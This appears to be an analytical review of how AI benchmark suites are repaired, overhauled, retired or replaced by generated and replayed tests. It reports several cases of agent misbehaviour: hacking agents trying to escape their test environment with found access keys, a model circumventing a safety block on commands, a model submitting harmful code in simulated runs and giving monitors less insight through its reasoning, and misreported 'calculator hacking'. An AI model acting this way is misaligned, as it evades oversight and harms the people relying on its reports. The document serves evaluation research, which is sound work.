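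XLANG Lab recommends that future suites monitor tasks continuously, with automatic alerts when something breaks, and replace unstable websites with simulated ones. It also recommends running a central evaluation service alongside the copies that users run themselves, and setting aside far more time and staff for maintenance. Finally, it recommends regular review cycles and detailed records of every fault and fix, which are both part of the procedure described above.

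The lab's policy was to change scorers wherever possible and reword tasks only when absolutely necessary. But the July 2025 release changed most of the instructions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that later inspected every task. Repairing the scorer first is evidently hard when the instructions are vague, because a scorer can't correctly grade a question that has several answers.

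The overhaul did not end the need for repairs. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the remaining tasks, and about another 10% relied on live data from the web. XLANG Lab had also changed about 10% of the instructions since July, which Epoch AI criticised for making results harder to compare over time. Some of the errors favoured the models. One task is to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet, but the scorer accepts any reduction, even one that makes the spreadsheet unreadable.

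A scoring error that passes a wrong answer may last longer than one that fails a correct answer. Developers who study their model's failures will notice a scorer that is too strict, but they have little reason to examine the passes. If the maintainers of a safety suite depend on developers' reports, their repairs could therefore make the suite more lenient over time, even if each repair is justified. Scripted harmful runs would help, because they test whether the scorer passes behavior it should fail.

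Meanwhile, agents improved quickly. The best system completed 61% of the repaired tasks in July 2025, and by mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5%. In June 2026, XLANG Lab released *OSWorld 2.0*, a separate suite of 108 long tasks. The median task takes a skilled person 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original tasks. According to Yu (2026), who supervises the work, building *OSWorld 2.0* took more than 20 people over a year.

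The new suite applies many lessons from the old one. It runs its own versions of 31 websites, so their layout can't change unexpectedly and they don't block automated visitors. Two people complete every task independently before release. Several strong agents then attempt it to expose correct solutions that the scorer would reject or cheating that it would miss. Some tasks have safety checks. In one, an agent uploading a project to a code-hosting site should notice that a file contains a secret access key.

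Each release of OSWorld 2.0 has a date in its name and bundles the tasks, the websites and the image of the computer. *LongHorizon-Harness (2026)*, which describes an agent system from an outside team, names the exact release it used. But the release name doesn't specify which models judge open-ended work and play the user. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles, while the outside team used Qwen 3.7-Plus. The judge accounts for only about 12% of the total score, but the simulated user can also affect what the agent does. A complete version label would have to include these models.

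### What OSWorld's history supports

OSWorld's maintainers patched the suite but still had to overhaul it, because they could only fix the faults they knew about. Many users had not reported faults, or had corrected their own copies, so a backlog had built up by 2025. The backlog shows that a team has to look for faults itself instead of waiting for reports, not that prompt repair fails.

Language models have made that search less work. When Wang and colleagues ran their auditing agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, it found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers had independently identified in 18 tasks. Of the agent's findings, 58% matched the maintainers' list, and some of the others were real faults that the list didn't include. People still have to review the results, but a team could run such an audit before every release instead of waiting 15 months for complaints to accumulate.

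The two OSWorld overhauls also had different causes. OSWorld-Verified was mostly a large batch of repairs, many of which the lab could have made one at a time if it had found the faults earlier. OSWorld 2.0 was a response to saturation, which repairs could not have prevented. Similarly, Terminal-Bench 3.0 introduced 74 harder tasks because the best agents' scores had bunched together near the top of the old scale. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. The Terminal-Bench project argues most strongly for small changes, but it still needed a new set of tasks. It hopes to avoid another complete replacement by adding and removing tasks gradually.

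Even well-maintained suites can quickly become easy. In the original paper, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. In a talk in early September 2026, less than three months after the suite's release, Mengqi Yuan of XLANG Lab reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had completed more than 45%. Self-hosted websites keep the tasks working longer, but they can't make a suite harder.

### Safety suites built on OSWorld

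Like *APEX-Harm*, safety suites built on OSWorld can inherit faults from the capability suite beneath them. OS-Harm, a safety suite by Kuntz and colleagues, adds 150 tasks to OSWorld's environment. *ORBIT (2026)* summarises these tasks as covering harmful user requests, hostile instructions planted in material the agent reads, and harmful actions nobody requested. OS-Harm appeared in June 2025, a month before XLANG Lab released its roughly 300 repairs. Setia and colleagues used OS-Harm unmodified in November 2026.

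OS-Harm avoids some of OSWorld's faults because a judge model scores safety from the record of what the agent did, so errors in OSWorld's scoring scripts don't affect the verdict. Problems in the environment still could. If a website blocks the agent or a program hasn't finished loading, the agent may never reach the harmful step and will look safe only because it couldn't do harm.

OS-Harm also has a weakness that no repair to OSWorld would fix. Setia and colleagues compared a judge that reads the record, as OS-Harm's does, with a verifier that inspects the state of the computer afterwards. Of 61 runs in which human reviewers had found harm, the judge caught 41 and the verifier 39. Each caught some that the other missed, so together they caught 47. Adding the verifier would therefore be a worthwhile repair, although it raised more false alarms than the judge, flagging 14 of 86 harmless runs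 compared with the judge's six.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) depends more directly on the original suite, building 45 safety tasks from 40 OSWorld tasks. It keeps the instructions and the scripts that check for success, but adds a hazard to the environment. One task asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history, and the hazard is a set of other entries that it should leave alone. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, finished every task but broke a safety rule in 37.8% of them.

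The suite uses only tasks that the same agent could complete in their original form. This is an easy way to guard against inherited faults, because it removes any task that was impossible or whose scorer rejected the agent's valid solution. It does not remove tasks whose scorer is too lenient. The check also covers the tasks only as they were on the day it was run, so a team that reuses the suite a year later should run the original tasks again first.

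Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's library of ready-made evaluations, includes a version of OSWorld that supports 246 of the original 369 tasks. Whenever XLANG Lab repairs one of those tasks in the original, somebody has to copy the repair into the Inspect Evals version. Version numbers for individual tasks would make this much easier, since the maintainers of a derived suite could list the repairs they lacked and decide which ones mattered.

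### Replacing tasks on a schedule

Rolling refresh regularly replaces old tasks with new ones that date from after the models' training data ends. This addresses contamination, which repairs do not. The capability suites LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench-Live are designed this way. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can score a model only on problems it could not have seen in training. SWE-bench-Live uses recent bug reports from software projects, and LiveBench uses recent material such as mathematics competitions.

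The protection lasts only while a team keeps adding tasks. If the team promises monthly additions but stops after a year, newer models' training data will soon cover the whole suite, leaving it no better protected than a fixed one. The date of a suite's newest task is therefore more useful to anyone choosing a suite than its announced update schedule.

Terminal-Bench has had frequent updates in 2026, with version 2.1 released on 6 May and version 4.0 out by 28 August. The maintainers remove tasks once solutions become public, and they plan to add new ones in later releases. This is not a full rolling refresh, because the latest release removed tasks without adding any and the maintainers do not choose tasks by the date of models' training data.

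Safety suites would be harder to refresh on a rolling basis. Programming contests provide a steady stream of dated problems with tested answers, but no similar source exists for harmful behaviour by office agents. A newly reported attack has a date, but it usually targets a particular product, so somebody has to rebuild it in a test environment, decide what a safe response would be and check the scorer against human judgement.

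Language models could write some of the new tasks, but OSWorld 2.0 suggests that people would still have to do most of the work. Its team used a model to generate many proposals quickly, but these tended to include unrealistic files, string together unrelated steps and leave openings for agents to cheat. Trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. A safety team that wanted 20 new tasks a month would need such annotators on its permanent staff, while a team that only repaired its existing tasks could manage with fewer.

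## The case for fixed versions and periodic overhauls

A safety team that can't keep trained annotators on staff all year may still be able to hire them for a few months. People who favour fixed versions would have the team hire annotators for each overhaul and leave the suite unchanged in between.

Regulators have the most to gain from fixed versions. Suppose a rule required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on a certain test. If the maintainers corrected a few scorers every month, an unchanged model could cross that line. Repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised some agents' scores by as much as 12 percentage points. With a fixed version, a regulator, a developer and an outside laboratory can all run the same test. Slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* agree that regulation needs stable measuring tools, but warn that official lists of benchmarks often cannot change as fast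 as the benchmarks go stale. A fixed version therefore helps a regulator only if its replacement arrives in time.

Small repairs also can't fix saturation or keep a suite current when the threat changes. If all the tasks share a faulty scoring method, a team can't fix the problem one task at a time.

### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* provides the fullest evidence on saturation. In it, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, examined 60 text-based suites covering areas such as reasoning, coding and factual accuracy, so the results mainly concern capability suites. The researchers distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably but still well below the suite's ceiling. Better models may still score clearly higher on a stagnated suite.

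To measure saturation, they take the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide it by an estimate of how much that gap could vary by chance:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Here *n* is the number of test items. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The researchers treat 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 60 suites, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

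That count depends heavily on the √n in the formula. The usual formula for sampling error divides by *n*, but the researchers used its square root so that a few enormous suites would not dominate the results. For a suite of 1,000 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 86%, the index is 0.79, which is high. With *n* in place of √n, it would be 0.0005, which is very low. When the researchers tried *n* on their data, only 11 of the 60 suites stayed in the same category, although most moved just one category and the ranking changed little. The study therefore ranks suites by saturation more reliably than it counts the saturated ones.

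The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are. It uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so a suite on which five models all score 30% would count as highly saturated. Such a suite may have faulty tasks that no model can pass, in which case it needs repair more than replacement.

SWE-bench Verified, the capability suite of programming problems, had some of these faults even though it was itself the product of an overhaul. As *Deprecating Benchmarks* recounts, OpenAI's reviewers filtered out 68.3% of the samples they checked from the original SWE-bench, mostly because of vague problem descriptions or tests that could reject correct solutions. OpenAI later stopped reporting scores on the new version too. According to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, OpenAI had found that many of the tasks models often failed still had tests that rejected working solutions, and that scores increasingly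 reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training. The overhaul had missed some of the faulty tests and could not have prevented later exposure to the code.

Suites can become saturated within two years. Of those released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. A team that overhauled its suite every two years could easily spend part of each cycle with a test that no longer separated the best models. Hiding the test items made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 suites had hidden items, too few to settle the question.

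### Hacking tests and a changed threat

Developers and governments use tests of hacking skill to judge whether a model is safe to release. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that existing tests could no longer support that judgement. The tests mostly consisted of isolated tasks, such as staged hacking puzzles or finding vulnerabilities that had already been fixed.

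David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that its agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025 the company considered such benchmarks "useless". Armadin sells AI-run attack testing, and its agents had extra training and help from human experts, so its results don't show how well an ordinary model would do. But others were building replacements too. In late June, Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, released a suite that measures whether a model can run code on a remote machine, gain higher privileges and reach a restricted network. US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing frontier models.

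Repairing the old puzzles would not have produced any of this. Even a puzzle with a flawless scorer can't show how far a model would get inside a company's network, or how much effort the attack would take. But realistic tests are harder to run safely. Slater described agents that tried to break out of their test environment using access keys they had found, so an overhaul may also require stronger containment.

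Anthropic announced a similar change for tests of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. With Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, it is creating a benchmark that measures what a jailbreak lets an attacker do, not just whether one is possible. Because this changes the definition of failure, a model with many trivial jailbreaks could do badly on the old kind of test and well on the new one. Releasing the change as a correction to an existing suite would therefore mislead anyone who compared the scores.

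### Longer tasks at METR

In January 2026, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, released Time Horizon 1.1, the first major revision of a capability suite it had introduced ten months earlier. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. It matters for safety because it indicates how much work a model can do on its own.

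The first version had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. The new version has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR added 73 tasks in all. It also removed 15 and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scorer had errors or a model could easily cheat. Of the resulting 228 tasks, 102 were unchanged. METR also moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute.

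The additions made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimated times for the rest. Timing one person on each of the other 26 would take at least 208 hours of skilled labor, which gives some idea of how much work a thorough overhaul of this suite would require.

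METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The rest were no longer available, would have needed major changes to the software around them, or had been too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes these changes mainly to the revised tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the new harness.

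The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time of the longest time horizons since 2023, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. Anyone planning an overhaul could avoid some of this by writing down the selection rule before collecting new tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps both sets of figures online, so readers can at least check the old ones.

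The new version soon had the same problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes it as "nearly saturated" and calls for still longer tasks. METR still listed version 1.1 as current in August 2026. A fixed annual schedule would have left METR with a nearly saturated suite for most of the year. An overhaul has to include tasks well beyond what the best current models can do, or its benefit may last only a few months.

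### A new scorer for a whole suite

*WebArena Verified* shows that an overhaul can improve a suite without adding harder tasks. The original WebArena, a capability suite, tests agents on self-contained copies of websites, including an online shop, a forum and GitLab. Some of its instructions were vague, and some of its scorers only checked for certain text in the agent's answer.

The new team audited all 812 tasks and replaced the scoring method throughout. Under the new method, described in ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, the agent reports in a fixed format what kind of task it carried out, whether it succeeded and what it found. The scorer converts dates, currencies and other common data types to a standard form, so that "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. It also reads a log of the traffic between the browser and the website, which shows what the agent did.

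These changes corrected errors in both directions. They reduced wrongly failed answers by about 11% for the one agent the team tested, and they exposed some false passes. In one of the original tasks, an agent asked to retrieve data could pass by opening the right page without retrieving anything.

The maintainers could have corrected the vague instructions one at a time, but they had good reason to change the answer format for every task at once. Converting a few tasks each month would have left the suite with two scoring methods, and an average score that mixed them, for a long time. The same reasoning would apply to a safety suite that replaced a judge model with a check of the files and accounts an agent leaves behind.

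Even at half an hour per task, auditing 812 tasks would take about 400 hours. Later corrections should take much less time because the scorer, like Terminal-Bench's, can work from saved results. But the original suite did not require this answer format, so evaluators would have to repeat most older runs to compare them with new ones.

### Repeated revisions of one exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a capability suite of very hard academic questions, has needed several revisions since it appeared in early 2025. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, first invited users to report errors. In April 2025 they settled on 2,500 questions, after removing the errors users had correctly identified. They also removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. To find these, they checked by hand each question that a model answered correctly only with a search tool.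 Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that models scored about the same as before. It keeps the earlier results in a separate section called HLE-preview.

Many errors seem to have survived the public search for them. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's makers partly replicated the finding, according to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*. This supports the argument for thorough reviews, since a systematic check of two subjects found a large problem only months after the public search ended. The check doesn't show that other subjects had as many errors.

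The same two organisations have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond when it revised its combined index of model capability in October. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original among its legacy evaluations. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on HLE-Diamond with 68%, so better models can still score higher. It scored 78% on the half of the questions that test reasoning and 58% on the half that test knowledge, so the reasoning questions will probably saturate sooner.

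A shorter exam costs less to run but separates models less well. GPT-6 Astra scored 64%, four points behind Opus 5.5. If the two scores were independent samples, that gap would be about 1.9 standard errors with 1,000 questions and about 3 with 2,500. Removing bad questions is worthwhile, but a team that removes more than half of a suite should consider writing replacements. The new questions are also public, so contamination remains a risk.

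### When to retire a suite

All these teams decided for themselves when a revision was due. *Deprecating Benchmarks* proposes a more formal procedure based on seven criteria:

| Criterion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are close to the ceiling | Several older suites of knowledge, mathematics and coding |
| Contamination | Models have memorised test items | Leaked questions |
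| Statistical bias | Unbalanced categories reward a simple strategy | A model calls every case normal, and most cases are |
| High error rate | Many labels or answers are wrong | 57% of the virology questions checked in MMLU, a suite of exam questions, had errors |
| Task obsolescence | The task is solved or no longer matters | Making words from a set of letters |
| Invalidated assumptions | A simplification no longer fits real use | Finding one fact in a long text, when real tasks need several |
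| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | Social conventions shift |

Statistical bias is easy to overlook in safety work. If nearly every request in a suite is harmful, a model that refuses everything will get an excellent score. Saturation is a weaker reason to retire a safety suite, because a saturated suite can still be used to test for regressions.

Some faults call only for partial deprecation, which in this framework means updating the suite and keeping the parts that still work. A team can, for example, rebalance the suite's categories or remove leaked items. Obsolete tasks and invalid assumptions usually require full retirement. The maintainers first assess the suite against the criteria, and they should repeat this review regularly. They then publish a report with their reasons, a timetable, possible replacements and advice on reading old results. Finally,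 they announce the decision wherever they announced the original suite, and contact important users directly.

Under the framework, teams should plan a suite's retirement when they create it, and the plan should include at least a way to archive the data and code. This is sensible because a university group may have no money or staff left by the time its suite needs to be retired. If nobody remains to retire a suite, a government agency or industry body could do so, with a process for appeals.

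*Deprecating Benchmarks* also recommends showing a version identifier wherever a score is reported. Earlier proposals did the same, including one in the paper on version 1.0 of AILuminate, a safety suite from the industry consortium MLCommons. The recommended form is a digital object identifier, the permanent code that publishers give to academic papers. *Deprecating Benchmarks* also recommends that readers assume any result from before a version change used the previous version. That is reasonable for old results but doesn't help with new ones, since a developer may keep using an old copy for months.

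WebArena Verified shows how precise an identifier may need to be. Its abstract describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, while ServiceNow's documentation describes one of 258, so a score on the hard subset means little without a version number. Each result file records the suite version, the task's revision number, and checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) for the scorer and the task data, so even an unannounced edit to a scorer changes its checksum.

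The framework sets no thresholds and describes its criteria as flexible guidance, similar to case law, so two agencies could disagree about whether to retire the same suite. The saturation index could supply a threshold, but changing how it treats sample size would change which suites crossed it. The framework also assumes that evaluators can immediately run a new version on the models tested on the old one. METR could not do this for some models because developers had withdrawn them. A retirement plan should therefore include running the new version on older models while they are still available.

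### Faults that cannot wait

The main objection to fixed versions is that known faults keep producing wrong scores until the next version. In a safety suite, a wrong pass can contribute to a decision to release a model. Waiting a year to correct a scorer so that results stay comparable would therefore be hard to defend.

Supporters of fixed versions can reply that a team can still issue urgent corrections between releases. *Deprecating Benchmarks* allows for this in its plan for the European Union, under which the AI Office would send notices after scheduled reviews and immediately when a critical flaw is discovered. Developers would then have a set period to update their published results.

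Artificial Analysis followed a similar course in 2026 with its index, which combines several capability suites. It launched version 4 in January. In August, it made a minor update that included a fix for grading errors in a set of banking tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Scores rose slightly and the ranking stayed largely the same. In September, it explained that it had held back larger changes to keep the index stable while companies launched major models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It then decided progress was too fast to wait for version 5, and issued an interim release that dropped one saturated suite, added two new ones and corrected some answer keys.

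Version 5 followed at the end of October. Claude Opus 5 had led the index in August with 63 points, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58. A reader who overlooked the version numbers might think the best models had gotten worse. Artificial Analysis launched a separate index alongside version 5 to track progress on one continuous scale.

Maintainers can make an urgent correction without replacing the original scores. If they have saved the models' outputs, they could publish a list of faulty tasks and report each model's corrected score beside the original. A regulator could then keep using the same version of the suite while seeing how much the fault affected the results. To keep these corrections from becoming frequent repairs, the maintainers could limit them to faults that might change a decision, such as a scorer that misses harm or a task that no longer gives the agent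 any chance to cause harm.

A fixed version still needs some staff throughout its life to look for these faults between releases. Humanity's Last Exam expanded this work after the FutureHouse investigation by launching HLE-Rolling, a version updated regularly in response to users' reports. Evaluators can use the fixed version for stable comparisons and the rolling one for the latest corrections. But developers may choose to report whichever makes their model look better.

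## The case for making new tests for every model

People who repair or overhaul suites expect successive models to take largely the same test. A third approach is to produce new tests for each model, so it would matter much less when the old ones went out of date. Anthropic points out that evaluations are slow to develop and can then become obsolete through contamination or saturation. When it launched its tool Petri in October 2025, Anthropic also argued that there is far more behaviour to check than researchers can test by hand.

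Two methods make it practical to create new tests for every model. In one, a language model writes and runs tests from a description of a behaviour. In the other, a developer replays recent conversations with real users and has the new model answer instead of the old one.

### Tests written by a model

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present an open-source tool that measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour. A researcher writes a configuration file, called a seed, which contains a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts, and settings such as the length of the conversations. Bloom then works in four stages:

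1. A model reads the description and examples, and writes a fuller account of the behaviour and how it might arise.
2. It invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a set of instructions for the target, the model under test.
3. It plays out each scenario with the target. It writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tools the target uses, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
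4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour.

The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. In a test of whether models favour themselves, the target might be shown several equally good abstracts for a research paper, told that it wrote one of them, and asked to pick the best.

The Bloom team took only a few days to devise, refine and generate suites for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation. It then ran them on 16 models in 19,200 conversations. *OSWorld 2.0* took over a year to build, but its team had to create working websites and files, while Bloom simulates them during each conversation. Bloom is also poorly suited to checking whether code runs or whether an agent has really finished a task.

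Petri uses a similar arrangement to look for problems nobody has specified in advance. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version. An auditor model receives a short description of a scenario, then plays the user and simulates the tools in a conversation with the target model for up to 30 turns. If the target refuses, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A judge then scores the transcript on 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy. A full run covers more than 170 scenarios and usually takes a few hours. The scenario descriptions are the same for every model, so only the conversations are new.

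### How well the generated tests work

To check Bloom's judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1's and 0.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised the correlations. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with three or four transcripts for each, so the result doesn't show how reliable the judge is on any one behaviour.

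In a second check, Gupta and colleagues gave copies of a Claude model hidden instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways. Bloom clearly separated the altered copy from the normal one in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the normal model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. This was a fairly easy test, because the hidden instructions used the same description of the behaviour that Bloom had received. A behaviour that nobody had described or that a model tried to hide would be harder to find.

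Anyone who generates a new suite for each model also needs to know whether two suites would rank the same models in the same order. Bloom ranked four Claude models for self-preference in the same order as Anthropic's own test, although it had worked from examples that imitated that test. The researchers then varied Bloom's settings and measured the agreement between the resulting rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. For *m* rankings without ties, the average rank correlation between any two is (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1), which is easier to interpret:

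| What the researchers varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's *W* | Average correlation between two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example transcripts | 5 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Maximum length of conversation | 4 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning effort of the testing model | 4 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.17 is close to zero, and with *p* = 0.21 the agreement could be due to chance. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias under nearly every setting, but the order of the other three depended heavily on how much the testing model reasoned. Bloom can therefore pick out a model that is clearly better than the rest, but small differences between models mean little unless the settings are the same.

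Critics object that generated tests are hard to reproduce, since Bloom writes different conversations each time it runs the same seed. Gupta and colleagues reply that the seed defines what the suite measures, and that repeated suites from one seed mostly gave similar rates. They ask users to publish the seed with every result. Bloom can also repeat exact prompts in single-question tests. But a seed specifies the models that write and judge the tests, so nobody can rerun it faithfully once a developer withdraws one of them.

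### Tests drawn from user traffic

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how OpenAI replays conversations from ChatGPT:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add them to the list of known ones.
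4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

Few safety tests include the last step, which checks whether the test predicted what happened to users. The researchers tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had improved the software after the model's release, so the forecasts were not quite made in advance.

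OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and passes this off as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

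Williams and colleagues also compared replay with a fixed suite of difficult prompts that OpenAI uses in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and the fixed suite in seven.

Three of the fixed suite's six misses concerned extremism, where none of the models had given an unsafe answer in its tests. In real use, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The suite missed this fivefold increase, which is a serious problem for the idea of keeping a saturated safety suite to catch regressions. In the other ten cases, replay was right in nine and the fixed suite in seven, a difference too small to prove much.

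Replay was also compared with the simplest forecast, that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average. It did better where behaviour had changed a lot, which is where a developer most needs a warning, and came closer in eight of 11 such categories.

### Use in system cards

Anthropic has used Petri in its safety assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but it bases its main claims about alignment on a larger internal audit of the same kind. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on that audit, and in September it reported a slight regression for Claude Mythos 5.1. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview lists both a Petri comparison with other developers' models and a test that replays transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's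 coding agent.

Petri 3.0 came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The release incorporated Bloom. According to Anthropic, an add-on called Dish can run the tests with the instructions and harness the target has in real use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies replay to coding agents. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex, its coding agent, and had both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol complete the final turn of each. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. If the flags are independent, the gap is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning,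 and the card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. Part of the gap may therefore be due to misbehaviour by Astra that the monitor missed.

The card also contains tests that OpenAI built after Astra had finished training, so Astra cannot have trained on them. In one, a second model blocks an agent's command as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

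The UK AI Security Institute also wrote a new test, after models attacked real open-source projects during hacking exercises. The test used an internal version of Petri in which other models simulated every tool, so Astra could do no real damage. Astra took malicious actions, such as submitting harmful code, in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Neither repairs nor a yearly overhaul would have produced this test in time for Astra's release.

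### What still needs upkeep

Making new tests for every model still requires maintenance, but of the descriptions, models and software that produce the tasks rather than the tasks themselves. Someone has to revise a description of sabotage when agents find new ways to commit it, and add to a list of known misbehaviour. For the Astra card, OpenAI increased the number of categories it tracks in Codex from six to 11.

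Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a revision similar to the overhauls of other suites. The team edited the existing scenarios by hand to make them more realistic, rebuilt a few from scratch and added 70 new ones, for a total of 181. It also added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because the opportunities to misbehave had become so inconspicuous that some models missed them. Anyone comparing the old and new scores might have wrongly concluded that those models had become more restrained.

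Results also depend on which model writes the tests. When Gupta and colleagues had different models run the same scenarios, most produced a gap of about six points between a normal model and one instructed to grow increasingly cheerful, but GPT-5 produced a gap of one point. If a developer withdrew the original testing model, a careless choice of replacement could make a behaviour seem to disappear. Petri's auditor and judge models have already changed. Its January release used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as auditors, while *Petri*, an independent web page about the tool, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 for the tests of Mythos Preview.

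Simulated tools need the most engineering. To replay Codex tasks, OpenAI has a language model imitate the tools, because letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues measured realism by asking another model, the judge, to pick the real run from a pair. At first the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. In the Astra tests it was 42.6%. OpenAI describes building the infrastructure as a one-time effort, but agents keep gaining new tools, and each will need a simulation.

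Simulated tests can also become saturated. Anthropic used an audience of simulated people to test whether a model could run an influence campaign. It classified the result for Mythos 5.1 as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated and partly because the audience wasn't human.

### Blind spots, private data and rare harms

A model that writes tests may miss the same dangers that the target fails to avoid, especially if one company trained both. In Bloom's published suites, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, played the user and judged the results, and several of the targets were Claude models. Petri 2.0 reduces the risk of relying on a single developer by using auditors from two companies and judges from three, but models trained on much the same text could still share a blind spot. Replayed traffic offers better protection because real users supply the situations. In a retrospective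 test, OpenAI's automatic search found calculator hacking, which none of its existing tests had been designed to catch, although a model still did the searching.

Traffic data has gaps too, partly to protect privacy. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying details first. The ChatGPT study excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file. The forecast could miss misbehaviour that occurs mostly in those settings.

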